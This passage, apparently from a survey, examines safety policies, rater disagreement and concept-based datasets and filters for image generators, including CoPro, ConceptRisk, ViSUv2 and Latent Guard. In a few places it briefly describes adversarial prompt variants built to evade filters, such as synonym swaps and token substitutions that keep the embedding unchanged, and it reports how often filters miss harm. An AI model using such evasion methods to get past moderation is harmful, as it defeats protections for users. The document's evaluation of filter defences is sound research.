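For this category, the law matters more than appearance, and a picture of a crime is seldom illegal. Ghosh and colleagues' policy prohibits a chatbot from helping with or encouraging crime, but lets it explain how crimes happen if the explanation is not detailed enough to serve as instructions. An equivalent policy for pictures would allow a scene from a heist film and block a diagram showing how to defeat a particular lock.

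Alcohol, tobacco, firearms and medicines are legal under certain conditions, such as the buyer's age, a licence or a prescription. Ghosh and colleagues put tobacco, alcohol and cannabis in the same category as illegal drugs, and forbid encouraging people to use any of them. This rule is hard to apply to a picture of adults drinking wine at a wedding, because the drinking is legal and whether the picture encourages it depends on who publishes it and for whom. The picture would be judged differently if one of the drinkers were a child.

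Firearms present a similar problem. One of Piao and colleagues' policies permits a photograph of a gun in a museum exhibit, but QwenGuard, an existing filter, classified a museum-style picture of an antique revolver as unsafe under that policy. An image about medicine can be unsafe because of the advice it gives. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon poster that recommends unsafe use of medication. A list of forbidden objects would miss this poster unless the list banned medicine altogether.

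Some offences have no distinctive appearance. An image of tax evasion may show only someone filling in a form, and an image of bribery may show only two people having lunch. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removed abstract risks from its dataset when an image could not reliably depict them.

Image generators can still help people commit such offences, for example by producing a convincing fake receipt for someone evading tax. Zhu and colleagues call this functional visual harm, which comes from what an image enables rather than what it depicts. Their 669 prompts cover five functions: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, simulating an app or website, imitating an authority, and packaging harmful material persuasively. The 11 generators they tested refused only 2.45% of the requests on average.

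Safety filters also did badly. Zhu and colleagues tested them on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same forms. The dedicated filters caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% when given only the image and 43% when also given the prompt. Much of the evidence of harm was therefore in the prompt.

The same experiment gives some support for asking a filter specific questions. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% of the harmful images when Zhu and colleagues gave it a general safety policy. It caught 90.8% when they had it check each function separately, by looking for relevant content, substantive harm, visual support for that harm, and any context that made the image benign. It flagged no harmless images in either case. However, the researchers used the same five functions to build the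 benchmark, so the method may do less well on harms they did not foresee.

### The same image under different rules

Laws differ on several of these cases. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects marching in support of Nazism with a swastika flag. Germany's Criminal Code prohibits the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching and reporting on current or historical events. A picture of friends enjoying a branded beer can be a lawful advertisement in the United States and an unlawful one in Norway, which bans almost all alcohol advertising. As in this example, a law may restrict how a picture is used rather than the picture itself.

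Company rules also vary. SafeVision summarizes OpenAI's policy as banning any nudity, which would exclude the marble Venus that a service with an exemption for art would accept. It also describes an Adobe rule against graphic violence or gore and a Google rule against inciting violence. A gory picture of a car crash breaks the Adobe rule but breaks the Google rule only if it encourages someone to cause harm.

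Some policies draw on the laws of particular countries. Ghosh and colleagues' rule on hate forbids prejudice towards any group protected by law in Germany, Britain, the United States "or any other country". Taken literally, this requires annotators to know every country's discrimination law. Their harassment rule lists "Age (40+)" among the protected characteristics. That threshold is familiar from US employment law, but it makes little sense as a general rule for judging whether a picture mocks someone for their age.

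Song and colleagues built a test around such differences. They combined seven risk categories with settings such as mainstream social media, family services, medical education, journalism and gaming to produce 28 policies. For instance, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational context, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. Each test case pairs an image with seven policies, one per category, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. Of the 265 images, 262 are safe in some cases and unsafe in others. The researchers chose images near policy boundaries, so the proportion would be much lower for ordinary images.

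Many filters failed to adjust to the changed rules. Llama Guard 4 gave the right verdict in 51.4% of cases, about the same as guessing, and scored 1.6 out of 100 for correctly changing its verdict when the policy changed. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 74.2% and 50.6. Song and colleagues trained their own filter on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. It reached 78.1% and 72.1, compared with 89% accuracy for people.

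To make the labels, Song and colleagues first had three AI models describe each image by answering factual questions, such as whether it contained a real weapon or had a medical context. Fixed rules then turned the answers into a verdict for each policy. When a policy changes, only the rules need rewriting because the descriptions remain valid. The descriptions also include facts that can make an image acceptable, such as a news or medical context, which a list of unsafe concepts would leave out.

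Piao and colleagues also had people label the same 62 pairs of images under each of their five policies. Each pair consists of a harmful image and an edited version with the harmful element removed, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. No image was unsafe under the most permissive policy, and 59% were unsafe under the strictest, which prohibits even a kiss. Only half of the images were harmful originals, so the strictest policy must have prohibited some of the edited versions too. An edited image that is safe under the policy its makers had in mind may therefore be unsafe under a stricter one.

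### How people judge the same images

People judge images differently even when the rules stay the same. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2025) examines why. The researchers recruited 637 people through the platform Prolific, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, and required no special training. Each participant saw about 50 of 1,000 generated images with their prompts, and rated each image on a five-point scale for harm to themselves and harm to others. Participants could also mark an image as biased, sexually explicit or violent, and add a comment. The researchers analysed the 5,372 comments, though a third of the participants wrote none.

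Some participants judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated technical faults as signs of harm and read a distorted face as one in pain. Participants mentioned fear in 233 comments, often about violent images but also about many images they had not marked as harmful.

Wang and colleagues also found that when nudity was present, people tended to label it and leave out other concerns, such as stereotypes or violence. They suggest that people find nudity easier to identify, whereas stereotyping is a matter of degree. People may therefore label an image of a half-dressed secretary only as sexual content, although the stereotype is just as objectionable. The researchers propose asking for a primary and a secondary label.

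These raters were members of the public, so they might have disagreed because they lacked training. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection in which five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 1,000 images and public ratings, and compared the trained raters' majority verdict with those of two filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

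| Type of harm | Images | All three: safe | All three: unsafe | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 | 16 | 127 |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 | 134 |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 | 142 |
| Total | 1,000 | 509 | 88 | 403 |

The trained raters and the filters differed least often on bias, mainly because they all tended to call those images safe. Bias was also the category where they most often missed harm that the public raters perceived. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of these ratings, reports that 25% of the images were safe according to most trained raters but unsafe according to the public. Agreement among trained raters and filters can therefore mean that they all miss the same harm, or that they are correctly applying a policy that many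 people consider too narrow.

The public raters also often disagreed with one another. Their reliability score was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both this score and the table exaggerate how often people would disagree about ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images on which the trained raters and the original submitter had been most evenly split. The sample therefore shows that trained raters do disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

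Ghosh and colleagues' text dataset is a better guide to the effect of training. Its 12 annotators had compulsory group training about every two weeks, a regularly updated list of questions and answers, and audits of their work, but they agreed only about 74% of the time. The majority chose "Needs Caution" for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled items, or 13%. Ambiguous cases therefore remained despite the training, but the number it resolved is unknown because there was no untrained group for comparison.

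The choice of annotators can also change an image's label. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one demographic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images that the comparison panels usually passed. That is only about 6% of the images, but it matters if the missed images all harm the same people.

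### Whether finer categories settle disputes

Zhang and colleagues started with ten categories, including hate, harassment and humiliation, when building TwoHamsters, a dataset of harmless concepts that become harmful in combination. Concept pairs that suggested religious defamation caused what they call "severe classification disputes" among those three categories. An image that mocks believers can attack a group, torment individuals and degrade them at the same time, so all three labels could reasonably apply.

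Zhang and colleagues responded by merging overlapping categories until six remained. The final list still separates hate speech and discrimination from harassment and defamation. Annotators no longer have to consider humiliation separately, but they could still disagree about whether religious defamation is hate or harassment. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their experts disagreed before or after the change, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

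Splitting a category into narrower ones can reduce the share of items that annotators label the same way, but it cannot increase that share unless their broader judgements change. Suppose two annotators agree that 90 of 100 images are violent and disagree about the other ten. If they must then label each violent image "weapons" or "blood", they may agree on only 70 of the 90. The 20 new disagreements do not matter to a service that blocks all violence, but they affect which images users see on a service that allows weapons and blocks blood.

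Splitting a category may change the broader judgements, though. Two annotators who disagree about whether a nude statue is "sexual" may both accept the label "non-sexual nudity", which resolves the dispute if they only disagreed about what "sexual" means. The new category would not help if one of them thought the service should block nude statues. I2P, UnsafeBench and the other schemes differ in how finely they divide harm, but they also use different images and annotators, so comparing their agreement rates would not isolate the effect of splitting. A direct test would have similar groups of annotators label the same images, one group using a short list of categories and the other a long one.

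A longer list of categories improved Ghosh and colleagues' filter, but only until they expanded its training data with 5,200 examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests. After that, its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.808 with the longer list, 0.813 with the core categories alone, and 0.812 with the core categories plus full definitions of what each forbids and allows. These differences are too small to favour any of the three. A filter may have learned the meaning of words such as "violence" well enough from its general training, whereas human annotators still need the definitions to apply a policy consistently.

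Clear rules for reaching a verdict may help people more than extra categories do. Song and colleagues gave people an image and the active policies, and these people reached the intended verdict 88% of the time on one half of the test and 90% on the other. These results are not directly comparable with the low reliability of the public ratings, because the images and measures were different. But it probably matters that Song and colleagues asked people to apply a stated rule, while the public raters were asked how harmful they found an image.

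One prompt in Wang and colleagues' study invoked the n-word. Every Black annotator who rated the image judged it safe, while every other annotator judged it unsafe. No list of categories would have settled the disagreement, because the annotators could all have accepted the concept-level label "racial slur" and remained just as divided about whether the image was harmful.

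## How a dataset is built from a list of unsafe concepts

Dataset builders can start with a list of unsafe concepts and have a language model write prompts for each one. A prompt written for "murder" is then automatically labelled "murder". This can avoid many disputes between annotators, who would otherwise have to decide which concept each collected prompt expresses. The builders still use judgement when they choose the concepts and write the instructions for the language model. Liu and colleagues published their instructions, and Ma and colleagues published both their instructions and their full concept list, so outsiders can check these choices.

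### CoPro: from concepts to prompts

Liu and colleagues released CoPro in July 2024. To build it, they first gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, a category such as hate or violence and some example terms, and asked for 50 further kinds of term. This produced 578 concepts for training and another 145 for testing whether a filter could recognise concepts it had not seen in training.

The example terms were a rough guide. Those for violence include several ethnic slurs, and those for hate include the ordinary word for a Jewish person. Some of the resulting concepts have similar problems. Poppi and colleagues, who later reused the 578 training concepts, show a group of them that includes "LGBTQ+ individuals", "homophobia" and "transphobia". A filter that applied this list literally could block a prompt for a picture of a gay couple's wedding, although the aim was presumably to catch attacks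 on gay people.

Mixtral then wrote the unsafe prompts. For each concept, it was instructed to write ten captions of at most 20 words that describe a scene and contain the exact concept word. The instructions excluded captions that merely refer to the word, such as one about a civil rights protester holding a sign with "fascism" crossed out. This keeps such harmless prompts out of the unsafe set, but no later step adds them to the safe set. The training data for a filter built on CoPro will therefore include few safe prompts that name fascism in order to oppose it.

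The good examples are less convincing. For the concept "gun", they include a detective touching his "trusted gun" and a lone figure in the moonlight with a gun strapped on. Either could come from an ordinary crime film. Another has no visible gun, only the smell of gunpowder. These examples teach the model to write prompts that contain the word, whether or not the scene is harmful.

Mixtral also wrote a safe version of each unsafe prompt. To test filters against rewording, Liu and colleagues made two variants of the unsafe prompts. For the first variant, a language model replaced the concept with a synonym, which sometimes damaged the sentence. In one prompt for "shoot", a police officer "gun downs pepper balls" to disperse a crowd. For the second variant, an algorithm replaced the concept with 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) chosen to keep the prompt's embedding almost the same.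 The researchers excluded the 1,000 words closest in meaning to each concept so that the algorithm could not pick a synonym.

The table shows how many unsafe prompts CoPro contains, before these variants. Developers use the validation prompts to set a filter's threshold.

| Concepts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578 training concepts | 32,528 | 3,000 | 8,172 |
| 145 held-out concepts | 0 | 3,000 | 9,826 |

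These add up to 56,526 unsafe prompts, or about 78 separately written ones per concept. The published total for CoPro is 226,104 prompts, exactly four times as many, so it apparently includes a safe counterpart, a synonym variant and an adversarial variant for each unsafe prompt. Only 65,056 prompts are for training, and half of those are safe.

Liu and colleagues also generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked them with NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects other inappropriate content. The detectors flagged 23.2% of the images from prompts with the exact concept word, compared with 47.1% for an earlier dataset, Unsafe Diffusion. The true rate may be higher, because the detectors can perform worse on generated images. Still, the result suggests that many CoPro prompts mention an unsafe concept without producing a harmful image.

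### ConceptRisk: adding pictures

ConceptRisk, which Ma and colleagues presented in November 2025, extends the procedure to video models that take a picture as well as a prompt. It has four categories: sexual content, violence and threats, hate and extremism, and illegal or regulated content. The researchers took concepts from existing blacklists and used Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to add more until each category had 50.

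For each concept, Grok-3 wrote 40 pairs of prompts, one describing a still picture and the other describing the motion in the video. The instruction gave a definition of the concept and its category, and required both prompts to include the concept word and the content to "clearly demonstrate unsafe characteristics". This is stricter than CoPro's instruction, which allows a prompt about a detective holding his own gun.

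Grok-3 then wrote safe versions of both prompts, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated one picture from the unsafe image prompt and one from its safe version. This produced 8,000 instances with two pictures each. Ma and colleagues checked by hand that the pictures were of good quality and matched their prompts. This check is easier for "bombing" than for a tax offence such as "claiming false deductions", which has no distinctive appearance.

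The two pictures and two text prompts in each instance can form four pairs. Three of them count as unsafe:

| Picture | Text prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Safe | Safe |

The mixed pairs exist to train a filter on harm that appears in only one of the two inputs, but the picture and text in a pair may not match. A picture of a burning warehouse could be paired with a text about children planting trees, whereas someone animating a picture would normally write a text that fits it. A filter might therefore learn to treat a mismatch as a sign that a pair is unsafe. Grok-3 rewrote the image and text prompts separately, so the safe pairs may not match perfectly either, which would make a mismatch a less reliable sign.

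Ma and colleagues use 80% of the instances in ConceptRisk for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Unlike CoPro, the dataset has no list of held-out concepts, so this split mainly tests a filter on new examples of concepts in its training data.

### Sorting 578 concepts into 28 categories

ViSUv2 (September 2026), the dataset of rewritten captions behind ShieldCLIP, instead starts with captions and then chooses an unsafe concept for each. Poppi and colleagues took about 195,000 photographs with human-written captions from two public collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and used CoPro's 578 training concepts to guide the rewriting. To avoid absurd combinations, they ranked the concepts by CLIP similarity to each caption and picked one at random from the top 50. A caption about a kitchen should therefore be more likely to receive "knives" than "terrorist".

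They also asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B to assign each concept to as many of 28 categories as fitted. "Rape", for example, belongs to the sexual, violence and abuse categories, so a developer who selects the data by any of these will find it.

The instruction required at least one category per concept, so the model could not answer that a concept was harmless. Even CoPro concepts such as "dumb" and "savage" had to be assigned a category. The concept label records what the researchers asked for, but the caption may express something else, as two examples from ViSUv2 show. Given "dumb" and a caption about a baseball player, the model wrote about "perverted players", a different kind of insult. Given "savage", it described a savage eating everything in a fridge, and a classifier judged that caption safe.

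According to the classifier, 17.2% of the captions that the model rewrote around a CoPro concept were safe. The rate for CoPro's own prompts may differ, because a different model wrote them under different instructions. But CoPro labels every prompt written for an unsafe concept as unsafe, so its labels would not show which of those prompts turned out safe.

ViSUv2's predecessor, ViSU, had 20 categories. Poppi and colleagues looked for gaps in four steps:

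1. They computed a CLIP embedding for each of the 20 category names and each of the 578 concepts.
2. They grouped the concepts into 30 clusters of similar embeddings.
3. They measured the cosine distance between each category and each cluster, and selected the eight clusters farthest from the existing categories.
4. They read the concepts in each of these clusters and chose a name for it with help from ChatGPT.

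The cluster containing "homophobia" and "transphobia" became "discrimination". The table lists all eight new categories and the I2P category that Poppi and colleagues count each one under when reporting results.

| New category in ViSUv2 | I2P category |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Hate |
| Extremist ideologies | Hate |
| Slurs | Hate |
| Body shaming | Harassment |
| Mental health issues | Self-harm |
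| Shocking | Shocking content |
| Vulgar humour | Shocking content |
| Substance abuse | Illegal activity |

This procedure finds neglected terms with little effort, but a cluster can be far from the old category names without being a new kind of harm. "Substance abuse" overlaps with "drug use", which ViSU already had, and "discrimination" overlaps with "hate". "Mental health issues" names a condition rather than a harm, so it could apply to a harmless picture of a woman in a therapist's waiting room.

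The procedure can also find a gap only if CoPro includes concepts that fall into it. None of the 28 categories is specifically about misinformation, copyright or the likeness of real people. *Six-CD* (2025), a benchmark for methods that remove concepts from image generators, covers some of these with 94 celebrities and 100 copyrighted characters. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that no predefined taxonomy can include every form of risk.

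### What ConceptRisk's list contains

Several of ConceptRisk's 200 concepts are ordinary words with a second, harmful meaning. The list gives them without context:

| Concept | Category in ConceptRisk | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Hate and extremism | Food |
| Slope | Hate and extremism | A hillside |
| Cutter | Hate and extremism | A tool or a small ship |
| Beaver | Sexual content | An animal |
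| Flashing | Sexual content | Giving off bursts of light |
| Battery | Violence and threats | A power source |
| Acid | Violence and threats | A laboratory chemical |

Grok-3 had a definition of each concept when it wrote the prompts, so the examples for "fruit" probably do use it as an insult. For the filter, Ma and colleagues represent each concept by the CLIP embedding of the word alone, without the definition, and CLIP learned "fruit" mostly from pictures of food. Training can partly correct this by associating "fruit" with hateful scenes, but the filter also needs harmless prompts about fruit, and the procedure doesn't deliberately include any. Embedding a short definition instead of the bare word might help.

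Other entries name a harm in the words of its critics. Twelve of the 50 concepts under hate and extremism are names for prejudice, such as "racism", "sexism" and "ageism". A user who wants a racist picture is unlikely to ask for "racism", but a teacher who wants an anti-racism poster probably will. These entries may still be useful if the filter learns what racist scenes look like, but matching the word is a poor way to find such scenes.

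The list also includes many near-synonyms as separate concepts, such as "massacre" and "slaughter", "emotional abuse" and "psychological abuse", "forced labor" and "involuntary servitude", and "nazi", "nazism" and "neo-nazi". So the number of distinct harms is well below 200. Four concepts are types of insurance or healthcare fraud ("provider fraud", "policyholder fraud", "medicare fraud" and "premium diversion").

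Near-synonyms cause a problem in contrastive training, because the method treats every other concept in a batch as a wrong answer. Suppose a filter matches a prompt for "massacre" equally well with "massacre" and "slaughter", and hardly at all with anything else. If both concepts are in the batch, "massacre" gets half the total score, and the penalty is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. If "slaughter" is absent, the penalty is close to zero. Training therefore pushes the filter to separate two words that mean almost the same thing.

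If Ma and colleagues filled their batches of 16 at random, each prompt for "massacre" would share a batch with a prompt for "slaughter" in about one of every fourteen passes through the training data, or about 36 times over the 500 passes they made. This probably has little effect on whether a prompt is judged safe or unsafe, since a match with either concept is enough to block it. It affects the concept-level label more, because a moderator could not rely on the label to tell the two concepts apart.

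The "illegal or regulated content" category includes almost nothing that is lawful but regulated. It omits alcohol, tobacco, firearms and prescription medicines, and includes gambling only as "illegal gambling". The main exception is "prostitution", which some countries license. A service that needs to keep cigarette advertisements away from children would find no suitable concept. The category also leans towards American law, with entries such as "grand larceny" and "violating OSHA regulations" (US workplace safety rules).

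### The cost of one category per concept

ConceptRisk gives each concept a single category, and some of the choices are surprising. "Swastika", "hate groups" and "mockery" are under violence and threats. So are "texting while driving" and "dangerous drugs", which would fit better under illegal content. "Homicide" and "murder for hire" are under illegal content. "Murder" itself is not on the list, so the prompt "a man gets murdered" would probably match a concept outside the violence category.

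These choices matter when a developer permits a whole category, as a maker of war films might permit violence. With ConceptRisk's categories, the filter would then stop checking for swastikas and hate groups but still block "homicide". Under ViSUv2's scheme, "swastika" could also belong to hate and stay blocked. A developer using ConceptRisk could instead permit individual concepts, but the categories would then save little work.

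Assigning a concept to a single category can also affect the examples generated for it. Grok-3 was instructed to include unsafe characteristics "relevant to the category", so its prompts for "swastika" may emphasise violence. If so, a filter trained on them would get too few examples of peaceful rallies with swastika banners. The same applies to "sexual assault", which is only under violence. The size of this effect would depend on the definitions Grok-3 received, which might mention hate or sex even if the category did not.

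A badly chosen category matters less for a filter that always checks all 200 concepts. Ma and colleagues built ConceptGuard on this data, and its training method compares inputs with concepts without using the categories directly. For such a filter, a badly chosen category mainly distorts the reported results. For example, a failure to detect swastikas would be counted as a failure to detect violence.

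### What the safe counterparts teach

A safe counterpart is most informative when it differs from the unsafe prompt only in the unsafe concept. Liu and colleagues say the language model produced theirs by removing the concept and leaving the rest unchanged. But they told the model to remove all negative content and turn the core idea into "a very positive statement", even one opposed to the original. In their instruction, Ma and colleagues asked for a coherent story, but also for a complete rewrite in "very positive, wholesome, and constructive expressions".

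Three invented prompts show the difference:

| Type of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt | A soldier shoots a prisoner in a muddy field |
| Smallest edit | A soldier feeds a prisoner in a muddy field |
| Very positive rewrite | Smiling neighbours plant sunflowers in a sunny field |

The smallest edit removes only the shooting, so a filter has to detect the shooting to tell the two prompts apart. The positive rewrite also changes the people, the weather and the mood, so a filter trained on many such pairs could learn to rely on tone alone, classifying gloomy prompts as unsafe and cheerful ones as safe. This is an inference from the published instructions, and the finished prompts may be closer to small edits than the instructions suggest.

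The training method limits how far a filter can rely on tone. In a ConceptRisk batch of 16, the filter has to match each unsafe input with its own concept instead of up to 15 others, and tone won't help it distinguish arson from bribery. It also has to score the unsafe input higher than the safe counterpart, and tone could help a great deal with that. Some unsafe prompts are also cheerful, such as a CoPro prompt that describes women sunbathing by a pool and is unsafe only because it uses an insulting word for them.

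The safe counterparts strongly affect what a filter learns. When Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard without them, its score on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the counterparts teach the filter to detect a difference in tone rather than the unsafe concept, it may still do well on test data made the same way, because that data will contain the same difference.

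Both instructions also tend to leave out safe prompts that are neutral or sad. "A surgeon stitches a wound", "mourners stand by a grave in the rain" and "rescuers search a collapsed building" express no unsafe concept, but a model told to remove everything negative would be unlikely to write them. Medical staff, journalists and novelists are likely to send such prompts, and a filter that relied on tone might block them. It might also miss harmful content with a cheerful tone, such as Zhu and colleagues' example of a cartoon poster recommending unsafe medication.

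ViSUv2 avoids the forced cheerfulness because its safe captions are the originals that people wrote to describe photographs. However, a language model wrote all the unsafe captions, so a model trained on this data could learn to recognise the language model's style. The 17.2% of rewritten captions that the classifier judged safe reduce this risk, because they show that style in safe text too. Few everyday photographs show surgery or disasters, so the gap in medical and news prompts probably remains.

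A researcher could test whether the filter relies on tone by rewriting the safe counterparts as sad or neutral scenes without adding an unsafe concept. If the filter's risk scores rose, it would be responding to tone. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys Latent Guard generate a new set of safe and unsafe prompts, and warn that their synthetic data may differ from what real users write. A developer doing so could also change the instruction to ask for the smallest possible edit, and add medical, news and grief scenes to the safe set.

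## Do concept labels detect more than safe/unsafe labels?

Liu and colleagues prefer detecting concepts partly because a safe/unsafe classifier needs data for every kind of harm and retraining for each new one. They also argue that detecting concepts is more accurate, and tested this by training the same architecture both ways. The version trained on concepts was about five percentage points more accurate, but the labels are only one possible reason for the difference.

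### How Latent Guard compares a prompt with a concept

Latent Guard adds a small trainable layer to a generator's text encoder and leaves the encoder itself unchanged. The encoder splits the concept *c* and the prompt *p* into tokens and produces one embedding for each token:

*z*(*c*) = *E*(*c*), *z*(*p*) = *E*(*p*)

Next, a mechanism called cross-attention finds the parts of the prompt that matter for this concept. Learned linear layers turn the concept's embeddings into queries, *Q*, and the prompt's embeddings into keys, *K*, and values, *V*. The layer then computes

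*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*), *h* = *AV*

where *d* is the length of each query and key. *QK*ᵀ scores each prompt token against the concept, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and *h* is the weighted average of the values. Suppose the concept is "murder" and the scaled scores for "a", "man", "gets" and "murdered" are 0, 0, 0 and 3. "Murdered" then receives a weight of 0.87 and each of the other words about 0.04. In a plain average, every word would count for 0.25.

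Latent Guard runs 16 of these calculations in parallel and combines the results into one embedding of the prompt. Another linear layer produces the concept's embedding. The queries come from the concept, so the same prompt has a different embedding for each concept on the list.

The layer learns through contrastive training. Let *s*(*c*, *x*) be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of concept *c* and prompt *x*. For a concept and its unsafe prompt *u*, the penalty has the form

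−log [ exp(*s*(*c*, *u*)/τ) / ( exp(*s*(*c*, *u*)/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*(*c*, *n*)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a temperature, as in CLIP, and the sum runs over the prompts *n* that should not match the concept. In a batch of 64 concepts, each concept has 127 such prompts: the unsafe prompts for the other 63 concepts, its own safe counterpart, and the other 63 safe counterparts. Every safe prompt therefore serves as a negative example for every concept, so the training uses safe/unsafe labels as well as concept labels.

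In symbols, the filter's decision rule for a prompt *p* and a threshold γ is

unsafe if min over *c* of [1 − *s*(*c*, *p*)] < γ

Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond, because the filter can compute and store the concept embeddings in advance.

### What happens when the list changes

Suppose the list contains "murder", "bribery" and "nudity", and the threshold γ is 0.5. A user asks for "a driver slips banknotes into a police officer's hand". The prompt's distances from the concepts, invented for this example, are 0.85 for murder, 0.20 for bribery and 0.90 for nudity. The smallest is below 0.5, so the filter blocks the prompt.

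If the developer removes "bribery", the smallest distance becomes 0.85 and the filter allows the same prompt without retraining. But if the list also contained "corruption", at a distance of 0.35, the filter would still block the prompt after the developer removed "bribery". To permit something, a developer may therefore have to find and remove every listed concept close to it.

### Results on CoPro's test prompts

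Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four other filters. Word matching searched each prompt for the listed terms. CLIPScore and BERTScore measured how close the prompt was to each listed concept, using existing embeddings from CLIP and from BERT, a language model. The fourth filter was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a larger language model, which classified each prompt without a list. The table shows the share of prompts each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts are safe, so guessing would score 0.5.

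| Test prompts | Word matching | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.805 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Synonym | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Adversarial | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| Explicit, new concepts | 0.895 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| Synonym, new concepts | 0.482 | 0.572 | 0.594 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
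| Adversarial, new concepts | 0.494 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

Explicit prompts contain the concept's own word, synonym prompts replace that word with a synonym, and adversarial prompts disguise it to evade filters. The last three rows cover the 145 concepts that were not in Latent Guard's training data. For these rows, the filters that use a list were given these concepts.

Word matching did best on explicit prompts for new concepts, which is unsurprising because CoPro's unsafe prompts had to include the exact word. It did no better than guessing when a synonym replaced the word. Liu and colleagues recommend running a word list first and using Latent Guard to catch rephrased prompts.

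The language model did better than Latent Guard on one kind of adversarial prompt, by 0.867 to 0.829 for the training concepts and 0.862 to 0.819 for the new ones. Latent Guard did better on three other kinds, by 0.870 to 0.793, 0.806 to 0.718 and 0.801 to 0.788. The language model took 0.383 seconds per prompt. It was a small general-purpose model trained to refuse fewer requests, so these results are weak evidence of how Latent Guard would compare with a dedicated safety filter or a current language model.

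The results for new concepts support the claim that a developer can change the concept list without retraining. Latent Guard scored almost the same on explicit prompts for new concepts (0.867) as for training concepts (0.868). The same language model wrote both sets of concepts from the same instructions, so many of the new ones may resemble the old ones. But Latent Guard did fairly well even after training on only 75 concepts, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a filter gives a random unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a random safe one, so it does not depend on the threshold. For explicit prompts about new concepts, the AUC was 0.884, compared with 0.944 after training on all 578 concepts.

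### The same architecture with safe/unsafe labels

The most relevant experiment compares Latent Guard with a safe/unsafe classifier. Liu and colleagues report that the classifier had the same architecture, frozen CLIP encoder and CoPro training prompts as Latent Guard. They tested both on two outside datasets, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++. I2P++ combines the unsafe prompts of I2P with harmless COCO captions. Latent Guard and the other filters that need a list used CoPro's 578 training concepts.

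| Filter | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, trained on concepts | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| Same architecture, trained on safe/unsafe labels | 0.737 | 0.654 |
| Language model | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| CLIPScore | 0.726 | 0.526 |
| Word matching | 0.472 | 0.485 |

Latent Guard correctly judged 57 more prompts per 1,000 than the classifier on Unsafe Diffusion (22% fewer errors) and 47 more on I2P++ (14% fewer). These results are stronger evidence than the CoPro results because the test prompts came from other datasets, so a filter could not succeed just by learning how CoPro's prompts are written. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to their training, which gives concepts more importance.

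The choice of threshold may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold γ separately on each outside dataset. They say they did this "for all methods", but they introduce the classifier later and don't say whether they also tuned its threshold. If they left it at a default value, Latent Guard had an advantage unrelated to its labels. This advantage could be large. On CoPro's explicit prompts, Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.985 but an accuracy of only 0.868, probably because the same threshold was used for all the CoPro tests. Comparing AUCs would have avoided the problem, but Liu and colleagues don't give one for the classifier.

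The architectures must also have differed somewhat, because Latent Guard's cross-attention takes its queries from the concept, and a safe/unsafe classifier has no concept. Liu and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. If the replacement was poor, the classifier would have been weaker for reasons unrelated to its labels.

The experiment may have changed the training method as well as the labels, because the classifier's description suggests that it used an ordinary classification loss rather than a contrastive one. A contrastive model trained with only safe/unsafe labels, by pulling unsafe prompts together and pushing safe ones away, would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

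The 5.7-point gap is probably not due to chance in the selection of prompts. Liu and colleagues' image counts imply that Unsafe Diffusion has at least 930 prompts, so the gap represents more than 50 of them. However, they give only one result for each model. Retraining a model from a different random start can change its accuracy, and they do not report by how much.

They also generated images from the prompts that each filter allowed, replaced blocked prompts with blank images, and ran detectors on the results. On Unsafe Diffusion, the share of unsafe images fell from 47.1% without a filter to 13.8% with the language model and 2.9% with Latent Guard. A filter that blocked every prompt would score 0% on this measure, so it may overstate Latent Guard's advantage, which is much smaller in the accuracy figures. Latent Guard misjudged 20.6% of the prompts, and many of these errors were probably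 harmless prompts that it blocked.

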